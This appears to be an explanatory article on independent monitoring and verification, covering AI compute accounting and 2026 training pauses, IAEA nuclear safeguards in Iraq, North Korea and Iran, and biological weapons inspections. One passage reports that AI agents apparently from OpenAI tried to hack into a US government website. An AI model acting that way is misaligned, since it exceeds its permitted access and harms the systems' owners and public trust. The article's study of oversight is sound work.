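# Independent monitoring and verification of AI and nanotechnology development

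## What monitoring, verification and transparency mean

Independent monitoring and verification let outsiders check whether the developers of a powerful technology are doing what they claim. International inspectors have used them for decades on nuclear material and chemical plants. Researchers now want to apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). Some have also proposed them for molecular manufacturing, which nobody has yet achieved and which would build products by using programmed mechanical control to position molecules.

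The claim "We have paused training of our largest model" illustrates most of the difficulties. Two leading AI companies made statements close to it in 2026: OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), and Anthropic in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). To decide whether to believe such a statement, an outsider would need to know what counts as training, whether a slightly smaller model would be exempt, where the machines are, and whether the company has disclosed all of them. The outsider would also need to know who inspected the machines, who paid for the inspection, and whether there are any consequences if training turns out to have continued.

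### How a developer trains an AI model

The models these companies build consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. The developer's chips run the model on a batch of data, usually text in which it has to predict what comes next. They then compute the error and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and repeat this over an enormous dataset. This stage, called pretraining, takes more time and money than any other. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

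Compute is the processing that all this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. An inspector can calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

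In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) base their whole scheme on accounting for compute. They argue that compute is a better target than electricity, which has too many other uses, or stored data and algorithms, which have a much smaller physical footprint than the machines. Frontier AI work occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, and inspectors can look for those chips.

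### Four terms that come apart

Monitoring is the continuing collection of information about an activity, by people or instruments. Verification is using that information to judge whether someone has kept a rule or made a true claim. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) handbook for officials, uses "verification" more broadly, to include gathering the information as well as judging it. The narrower usage is more helpful because people often do one without the other. For example, a seismometer records tremors whether or not a treaty bans nuclear tests, and verification begins when an analyst asks whether a particular tremor was a forbidden explosion.

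Transparency means making information available to outsiders, whether or not anyone checks it. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its v3.2 model, which its main American rivals do not do with their leading models. The accompanying document did not mention any safety tests before release, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that outsiders could not know whether the company had run any.

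Arms control routinely involves verification without transparency. Inspectors often work under managed access, meaning agreed limits that let the host protect secrets unrelated to what is being verified. UNIDIR explains that the host may cover equipment or switch off certain computers during the visit. Inspectors usually have a legal duty to keep sensitive information confidential, so the public may learn little beyond whether the site passed.

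A monitor is independent when the monitored party does not control its appointment, pay, access or publications. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's extensive system for monitoring its own models. Classifiers inspect a model's activity at every token (a fragment of text) it produces, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. This may well be very good monitoring, but it is not independent. Transluce, an outside AI evaluator, reported in September 2026 that agents which appeared to come from OpenAI had tried to hack into a US Department of Education website. The Los Angeles Times noted that OpenAI had not confirmed this. Transluce is independent of OpenAI, but it apparently lacked the access to establish whose agents they were.

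### The parts of a protocol

A verification protocol starts with a rule precise enough that an inspector can tell whether it has been broken. "Paused training" is too vague. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment and put the largest planned run on hold, but smaller-scale training continued. Smaller internal research also continued during Anthropic's delay in November. Neither company hid this, but the word "paused" doesn't specify which training stopped. A checkable rule could limit the company to 10^24 FLOP for training any one model between 1 December and 15 January, on any machines it owns or rents.

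UNIDIR observes that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because finding a single banned item proves a violation. This encouraged American and Soviet negotiators to ban all intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 1987 rather than allow each side a few. For AI, a precise numerical limit is only a proxy for what people care about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses thresholds on pretraining compute. It acknowledges that restricting dangerous development directly would be better, but argues that AI safety is not yet understood well enough to do so.

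The developer then makes a declaration, stating what it holds and does. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, a "Prover" declares to a "Verifier" which large clusters of chips it owns and what it has run on them, including the weights, training data and code. Because those are a company's most valuable secrets, the Verifier would have access to the declaration only through technology that lets it run agreed tests and learn little more than the results.

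The parties also have to agree which buildings or systems the monitor may enter, and at how much notice. The next step is measurement, which may mean counting chips, reading a power meter, weighing a drum of uranium or interviewing staff. The monitor compares the measurements with the declaration and reports its judgement to whoever the agreement names. That judgement has to allow for instrument error and honest mistakes.

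The body that checks compliance is usually not the one that responds to violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, judges compliance and leaves enforcement to governments, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues propose escalating steps: ask for clarification, investigate the point, demand more intrusive checks of narrow scope, demand a temporary shutdown of particular clusters, and finally impose partial penalties. They also suggest that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. Without such a clause, a party could hide cheating by refusing checks.

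### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The IAEA (2013) holds that under its standard agreements it has "both the right and the obligation" to verify correctness and completeness. Its Board reaffirmed this in 1995, four years after inspectors uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021).

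Checking correctness is laborious but well defined, because the inspector can work through a list of declared items. Checking completeness means showing that nothing undeclared exists anywhere in a country or company, and the declaration doesn't show where to look. According to an article from the IAEA, nobody can deal with the completeness problem effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state, which a state with something to hide has the least reason to give.

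For AI, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) names two violations that monitors would have to detect: data centres that breach the agreement, and forbidden training runs inside data centres they already know about. Baker and colleagues distinguish four cases. A developer might declare a run falsely, honestly declare a run that breaks the rule, omit a run on a declared cluster from its log, or own an undeclared cluster. The first is a failure of correctness and the second a failure of compliance. The other two are omissions, and they matter most for the paused-training claim. An inspector with access could easily confirm that the main cluster had stopped training, but the company might still be training the same model on rented chips in another country.

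### What a sample can detect

Inspectors seldom check everything. Suppose a declaration lists N items, a share f of them breaks the rule, and an inspector picks n at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − f of turning up a compliant item, so the chance that all n picks do is about (1 − f)^n. The detection probability, the chance of finding at least one violation, is therefore about

1 − (1 − f)^n

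With f = 1% and n = 100, this comes to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 300 inspections. This approximation doesn't depend on N, so a hundred random checks do almost as well on a list of a million items as on a list of ten thousand. On short lists the true figure is a little higher, about 65% for N = 1,000, because the inspector never picks the same item twice.

Nuclear inspectors calculate how many items they must check from the detection probability they want. The IAEA (2022), in its glossary of safeguards terms, gives the formula n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up, where n is the number of items to check, N is the total number of items, β is the chance of a miss that the agency will accept, and D is the smallest number of falsified items that would yield the amount of material it is concerned about. The agency commonly uses detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%, which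 require 23, 67 and 206 checks for a store of 1,000 items with D = 10.

Both formulas assume that an inspector who measures a bad item will recognise it. If the instrument detects only 80% of the bad items it measures, the 63% above falls to 55%. A cheat can make detection less likely either by removing a little material from many items, which makes each defect hard to measure, or by emptying a few items completely, which leaves fewer bad items for the inspector to find.

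Neither formula accounts for undeclared items. An inspector who checks all 1,000 declared servers and finds no violations still knows nothing about another 200 in an undeclared warehouse. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the route monitors watch least well, so a regime's overall detection probability is roughly that of its weakest part. Money for sampling more of the declared servers would therefore be better spent searching for undeclared sites.

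### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

Detection probability is the chance of an alarm given a violation. People who receive an inspection report want the reverse, the chance of a violation given an alarm, and Bayes' rule supplies it. Suppose that 2% of developers cheat, that a test catches 95% of cheats, and that it wrongly flags 5% of honest developers. Out of 10,000 developers, 200 cheat and the test flags 190 of them. The other 9,800 are honest, and the test flags 490 of those too. Only 190 of the 680 alarms are deserved:

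P(cheating | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 28%

Among the 9,320 developers with a clean result, 10 are cheats, or about 0.1%.

Imposing penalties after the first alarm would punish an honest developer nearly three times in four, which is the best reason to request clarification first. If a second test of the same quality, with errors unrelated to those of the first, also raises an alarm, the chance of cheating rises to about 88%. Lowering the false-alarm rate also makes each alarm stronger evidence of cheating. The IAEA generally sets its false-alarm probability at a small value such as 1%, and at that rate the first alarm in this example would mean a 66% chance of cheating.

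The 0.1% figure should be trusted less than it usually is, because it holds only if the test works against every kind of cheating. Suppose half of the cheats keep their violations off the list, where the test cannot detect them, so these cheats trigger alarms no more often than honest developers do. A clean result then lowers the chance of cheating only from 2% to about 1.1%, which is a small reduction for the effort of an inspection.

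The observer's initial suspicion also matters, and nobody measures it. If a rival government's suspicion starts at 30%, a clean result from the original test still leaves it at about 2%, the level at which the more trusting observer started. UNIDIR makes this point in political terms, saying that the burden on verification is considerable between enemies and that even small or unintentional violations can look dangerous.

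### Which claims anyone can check

Claims about quantities are the easiest to verify, provided the items being counted are large and stay in one place. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Verifying claims about events depends on the traces those events leave, such as logs, power records and saved copies of the weights. A claim that something did not happen raises the completeness problem again.

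Instruments cannot measure intentions. Nuclear inspectors check capabilities instead because, as UNIDIR puts it, every party with dual-use technology could misuse it, whatever it now intends. There is also no evidence of future behaviour to collect yet.

One announcement can mix all of these. In its November statement, Anthropic reported that it had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, that pretraining of its next model would move from November to January, that it was acting to reach a higher standard of safety, and that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress on security. An auditor with enough access could count the fixes and monitor the clusters to check the delay. Internal records might contradict the company's account of its motive but could hardly prove it. The last commitment depends on the company's own judgment, as does OpenAI's September promise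 to resume training "only when we are confident" in its additional safeguards. No outsider could catch either company breaking a promise in that form. To make such a promise checkable, the company would have to name the safeguards and the test they must pass, and let someone else run the test before training resumes.

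## Nuclear safeguards: declared material and hidden plants

The IAEA has inspected civil nuclear programmes since the 1960s, under a system called safeguards. Most states without nuclear weapons have signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including any they fail to declare. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) instead offer a list of facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. Neither arrangement covers warheads, and inspectors need different methods to check those without learning their designs.

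In a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA tries to detect the removal of declared material, the secret production of material inside declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. Inspectors detect removal by counting and measuring the declared material. Most of their failures have been in detecting undeclared material or activities outside the declared plants.

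Safeguards take a lot of routine work. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, checked more than 24,000 seals, ran nearly 1,400 cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

### From declaration to inspection

A state first sends the agency the design of each nuclear plant, including its layout, what material it will hold and how that material will move. Inspectors then walk through the plant and compare it with the design, because an extra pipe or door could let material leave unmonitored.

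The agency uses the design to divide the plant into material balance areas, which are zones where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves and periodically take stock of what is inside. The operator keeps a ledger for each area, and the state sends the agency reports based on it. Inspectors compare the ledger with the reports, count the items in store, and choose a random sample of them using the formula given earlier. They weigh the chosen items, measure their radiation, and send small quantities of some to a laboratory for chemical analysis.

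According to the IAEA, a state could try to defeat these checks by falsifying records, using dummy fuel assemblies, obstructing inspectors, or borrowing material from another plant during the inspection. Inspectors can measure radiation to expose a dummy that has the right appearance and weight, and they can counter borrowing by visiting both plants at the same time. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools for possible use on AI.

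### The material balance

At the end of each accounting period, usually about a year, the operator takes stock and the inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 250 kg and has 447 kg at the end. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. A difference like this can arise without theft, because powder settles in pipes and glove boxes, solutions leave residues in tanks, and every instrument has some error. MUF can also be negative, when the operator appears to have more material than the ledger shows. Inspectors have to decide whether the figure is larger than ordinary errors would explain.

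They also need to know how much missing material would matter. The agency uses a measure called the significant quantity, the approximate amount with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235. Below that level, the significant quantity rises to 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material needs further enrichment before use in a bomb. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they are higher than the amount a finished weapon needs; the bomb dropped on Nagasaki held about 6 kg of plutonium.

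Timing matters as well as quantity, since discovering a theft is of little use once the thief has built a weapon. The agency's standard timeliness goals are to detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, within three months if it is still inside used reactor fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. These goals roughly follow the IAEA's estimates of how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts: one to three weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, one to three months for used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. For material that is already metal, the estimate is only seven to ten days, so a monthly check could come too late. The estimates leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon, but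 they assume that the state has already built and tested everything else.

### Eight tonnes of plutonium a year

Accountancy works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count. It works less well in a reprocessing plant, where the operator dissolves used fuel in acid and separates the plutonium from the solution. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes a year. If measurements of that flow have an uncertainty of 1%, then

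0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg = 10 significant quantities

If the 80 kg is one standard deviation and the errors follow a normal distribution, an inspector who accepts a false alarm in 5% of years must ignore any MUF below about 132 kg. If somebody removes one significant quantity over the year, the chance of an alarm rises from 5% to about 6%. The chance reaches 95% only if they take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

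Better instruments could narrow the gap but not close it. Detecting the loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, at the same false-alarm rate, requires an uncertainty of about 2.4 kg, which is 0.03% of the plant's annual flow.

Drawing up a balance every month helps against sudden theft. About 667 kg passes through the plant in a month, so a 1% measurement error is 6.7 kg. If someone removed 8 kg at once, the alarm would go off about one time in three. But a thief who takes two-thirds of a kilogram each month has only about a 6% chance of setting off the alarm in any one month. With twelve tests a year at a 5% false-alarm rate, a plant where nothing is stolen has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. These figures overstate how well the method works, because they ignore errors in measuring the stock still in the pipes and instruments that err in the same direction every month.

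### Seals and cameras

Because the balance cannot rule out a theft of this size, inspectors also watch the routes by which material could leave, a practice they call containment and surveillance. Containment relies on walls, tanks and seals, and surveillance mainly on cameras.

A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, so it does not have to be strong. For one common type, the inspector records a unique pattern of scratches on the inside of a small metal cap, then threads a wire through the container's lid and closes the ends of the wire inside the cap. On a later visit, the inspector removes the cap and sends it to be compared with the record. Cameras take pictures at intervals or when something moves, and protect the files against alteration. At large reprocessing plants, the agency also installs instruments that track the level of liquid in tanks, and keeps inspectors on site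 while the plants are running.

These measures give the agency continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets it rely on earlier measurements. If inspectors measured a drum of plutonium in January and its seal is intact in June, they do not need to measure it again.

Seals and cameras cannot measure how much material is missing. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors have to measure the material again. A camera at an unauthorised exit does not help if the operator sends plutonium through the normal exit and understates the amount in each shipment. Containment and surveillance make large thefts from a declared plant much harder, because the thief has to defeat several systems at once, but nobody can calculate their probability of detection as reliably as for sampling. They also do not cover plants where the agency has never installed a camera.

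### Iraq, 1991

Iraq had hidden nuclear plants. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and checked the fuel for its research reactors. They found the declared material there and reported no diversion.

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider access than any safeguards agreement allowed. Its inspectors uncovered a programme to enrich uranium with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that American engineers had used for the first atomic bombs. In June 1991, inspectors near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying the machines away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq had built a calutron plant at Tarmiya and was building another at Ash Sharqat. It was also developing centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Some of the secret work was done at Tuwaitha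 itself, in buildings that inspectors had not visited.

The agency's earlier inspections had reached correct conclusions about the material Iraq declared. In practice, though, the agency had checked only the places and material on Iraq's list, although its agreement covered all nuclear material in the country.

Even the declared fuel was less secure than the inspection reports suggested. In 1995 Iraq admitted that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and build one bomb. The plan relied on the months-long gaps between inspections. The Gulf War stopped the work, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel.

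Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat 1991 as a dividing line in nuclear safeguards. After that year, the IAEA could no longer treat the correctness of a state's declaration as good evidence that it was complete.

### North Korea, 1992

The agency's next major case went better. In May 1992 North Korea made its first declaration under its new safeguards agreement. It reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation at its Yongbyon nuclear complex in 1990.

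Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing building and took samples of the plutonium and the waste. Laboratories could then work out when North Korea had separated the plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so any americium in the separated plutonium has formed since then. About 4.7% of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium after one year, and about 9.2% after two. A chemist can calculate the date of separation from the ratio of the two isotopes.

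The samples gave several dates, which pointed to operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The composition of the waste also didn't match that of the declared plutonium, so there had to be plutonium that North Korea had not declared. The samples could not establish how much. Outside estimates ran from very little to several kilograms, and American intelligence agencies thought there might be enough for one or two bombs.

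To settle the amount, the agency needed to examine two sites that were visible in American satellite images and probably held reprocessing waste. North Korea claimed they were military sites and refused entry. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, a power it had under its standard agreements but had hardly ever used. North Korea refused again and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. In April the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states that oversee the agency, reported North Korea to the Security Council.

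The inspectors had caught a false declaration within months through laboratory analysis of traces on a wiped surface, but they could not determine how much plutonium was missing without access to the waste.

### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the agency began a review, Programme 93+2, of how it could verify completeness as well as correctness. It found that its existing powers allowed some measures, including taking environmental samples at places its inspectors already visited. Others required states to grant it additional powers, and in 1997 its Board approved a model for a new agreement, the Additional Protocol.

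In addition to its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol has to declare uranium mines, research on enrichment and reprocessing even where no nuclear material is present, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. The last requirement closes the gap that Iraq used at Tuwaitha. The wider declaration also gives inspectors more chances to notice inconsistencies, such as a country that makes centrifuge parts but declares no centrifuges.

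The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". They can normally visit any place on a declared nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. Elsewhere they can ask to visit a location to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and can take environmental samples there. The state may insist on managed access. The agency still cannot search the whole country at will, and generally needs some reason to look in a particular place.

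Environmental sampling usually means wiping a surface with a clean cotton cloth. Enrichment and reprocessing release microscopic particles, which settle on walls, benches and clothing and are very hard to remove completely. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle. If a state has declared enrichment only up to 5% and a particle is 60% uranium-235, the inspectors know that the declared enrichment can't explain it, though the particle could have arrived on imported equipment.

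The agency considers drawing its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use, only if the state has the protocol in force. It first drew this conclusion in 1999. Hiroshima for Peace reported in 2023 that the agency had drawn it for 72 states and was still evaluating another 60. For 45 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, the agency would vouch only for declared material. According to an undated IAEA brochure, 136 states have protocols in force. Joining is voluntary, and a state planning a secret plant has a reason not to join.

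### Iran after the strikes

Iran applied the protocol provisionally until February 2021. Since then, inspectors have had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, and the agency does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. Iran also stopped following a rule that requires states to submit design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. Under the older rule, Iran could wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

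On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing for years to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

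The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimated that Iran held 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. At 60%, the 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile* (2025) reported a similar figure from the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, who said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs but that this did not mean Iran had one.

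The agency has since lost continuity of knowledge at the bombed sites. Inspectors have an opening stock for June 2025 but no later figures to put in the balance equation. The bombing may have buried or scattered some of the uranium or damaged its containers, and Iran may have moved some. If inspectors returned, they would have to find and measure all the material again, and they might never be able to tell whether a shortfall came from diversion or the bombing.

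Some monitoring resumed under an agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025. Iran let inspectors visit undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr power station and a research reactor in Tehran, but not the bombed ones. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November. Early in 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and verification stopped. In the months up to early June, inspectors visited only Bushehr.

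The Board took fifteen months to act on its own finding. In a joint statement published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States complained that the Board had repeatedly delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council in the hope of better cooperation. They said Iran had allowed no access to any nuclear facility during the latest reporting period. The Board referred the case in September 2026, its first referral of Iran in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month.

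The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) quotes the agency's report of 13 November 2026, which says it is still "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The agency cannot locate the 440.9 kg, or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. It does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). None of this is evidence that Iran is building a bomb. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reported that Grossi said in October there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its bombed facilities, although he could not vouch for a plant whose location he didn't know.

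Iran argues that it has no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks, and accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The agency replies that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The agency is probably right about the law, but Iran's complaint points to a practical weakness in declarations. Inspectors learn from them where the valuable plants are, and a government that expects this information to reach an enemy's air force has a reason to withhold it. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the four Western governments again pressed Iran to readmit inspectors and accused it of "stonewalling".

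### Scarce material, large plants and detectable traces

Safeguards work as well as they do because of the physics of nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and ordinary suppliers sell neither. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, so obtaining 25 kg of uranium-235 would take about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium even if the enrichment plant wasted nothing. Making plutonium in quantity requires a reactor, which gives off a lot of heat, and a heavily shielded reprocessing plant. Reprocessing also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can sometimes detect at a distance.

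Enrichment is easier to hide. Iraq's calutrons needed large buildings and a lot of electricity, but a centrifuge plant can fit in a tunnel and draws much less power. It still needs hundreds or thousands of precisely made machines and a supply of uranium gas. The Additional Protocol therefore covers mines and component factories, where inspectors may find signs of a secret plant before they find the plant itself.

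Finished nuclear material is far easier to hide than the industry that makes it. Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, stored as solid uranium hexafluoride, would take up about 130 litres without its containers, less than a bathtub. Inspectors therefore try to measure material as plants produce it and keep it under seal from then on.

Satellites can track construction at sites closed to inspectors, but they cannot measure a stockpile. North Korea expelled the agency's last inspectors in 2009. In November 2026 Grossi told the Board that work on an extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant had begun in mid-September and that the exterior was complete by the end of October, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*. Inspectors would have to enter the plant to determine how much uranium it produces.

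## Biological weapons: inspections where the equipment is ordinary

Bacteria are harder for inspectors to track than uranium, which is scarce and doesn't reproduce. A bacterium that divides every half hour multiplies about a millionfold in ten hours if it has enough food, so a government can destroy its stock of anthrax before a visit, keep a single vial, and regrow the stock afterwards. Biological inspections have no threshold quantity equivalent to the 8 kg of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards. In *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program*, Sines reports a policy forum's warning that even a few days without inspections would let Iraq start making agents in bulk again.

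The equipment is also ordinary. Makers of vaccines, antibiotics and beer grow microbes in fermenters, which are tanks with controlled temperature and air supply. According to UNMOVIC, the UN body that inspected Iraq in 2002 and 2003, an early Iraqi weapons laboratory got its first incubators, centrifuges and microscopes from the Ministry of Health. Around 1999 the US Defense Department bought commercial equipment and built a small germ plant in the Nevada desert, to learn whether a hostile state or terrorist group could do so unnoticed. The plant grew only harmless bacteria, and the department called the project defensive. An inspector who found an identical plant in another country would have had to work out what its owners intended.

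### A treaty without inspectors

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons in war. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, members also promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. A ban based on purpose has the advantage of covering organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972, but it also means that a flask of anthrax that is legal in a vaccine laboratory may be illegal elsewhere.

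The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and had 189 members by 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). It has no inspectorate, only a handful of support staff in Geneva. Members are supposed to submit annual declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but this duty is political rather than legal. Many members never submit them, and nobody checks the contents. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. Russia did this in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China also voted for an investigation.

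Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings, argues in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that the treaty has still succeeded, because biological weapons never spread as widely as many people feared. He may be right, although the treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from developing them, and military doubts about weapons that can infect the attacker's own side probably also limited their spread.

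### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that held the convention's official text, ran the largest known biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made some real medicines and developed weapons for the armed forces.

The first strong sign reached outsiders by accident, when an anthrax outbreak killed people in Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. An American team under the biologist Matthew Meselson reached the city only in 1992. They interviewed the victims' families, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, a pattern that contaminated meat would not produce. The team documented 66 deaths; New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their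 Future* gives more than 100.

Most of what outsiders know about the rest of the programme came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a network of institutes working on weapons, including antibiotic-resistant plague. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. He said the whole programme had employed up to 60,000 people and could produce anthrax and smallpox by the tonne. Specialists still dispute some of Alibek's claims, but the two men independently described the same organisation.

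Britain and the United States used Pasechnik's information to press for visits, and in January 1991 their experts toured four Biopreparat sites. The Soviet hosts had had time to clean up, but the visitors still saw aerosol test chambers and far more production capacity than the hosts' explanations required. At the Vector institute in Siberia, a staff member mentioned work on smallpox, which senior officials promptly denied. At the time, the World Health Organization allowed smallpox work at only one Soviet laboratory, in Moscow.

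President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to non-military biological sites in all three countries. Western teams visited more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian officials visited American and British ones, including premises of the drug company Pfizer. The three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military sites, and Russia's main military biological laboratories have stayed closed to foreign inspectors.

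The visits therefore established that the buildings did not fit their cover stories, which was far more than the treaty itself had revealed, but they could not establish whether Russia had ended the programme. New Paradigms Forum complains that Russia never properly declared the programme's end, and that Vladimir Putin has gone back to denying that it existed. Outsiders had more success where a new government welcomed them. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that in October 2001 Uzbekistan accepted up to $6 million in American aid, partly to dismantle former Soviet weapons facilities on its territory.

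### Seventeen tonnes of growth medium

Iraq had signed but not ratified the convention when it built its biological weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had powers that no peacetime inspectorate has had. Its inspectors could go anywhere, often without notice, and Iraq could not sell its oil freely until the Council was satisfied.

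For four years Iraq maintained that it had only ever done a little defensive research, with a staff of ten. UNSCOM could not find weapons to disprove this, so it looked into Iraq's supply of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which microbes grow in a laboratory or fermenter. Iraq bought the medium abroad by weight. Unlike microbes, the medium cannot be regrown, and each sale leaves a record with both the supplier and the buyer.

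In a report to the Security Council published by the United Nations (1995), UNSCOM set out the comparison. A state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39,000 kg of complex growth medium in 1988, supposedly for diagnostic tests in hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate the shipment would have lasted about 195 years, and the manufacturer guaranteed it for four or five. UNSCOM found some 22 tonnes still in store:

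39 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes in store = 17 tonnes unexplained

Even if all of Iraq's hospitals had used only this shipment from 1988 to 1994, together they would have used less than 1.4 tonnes of it.

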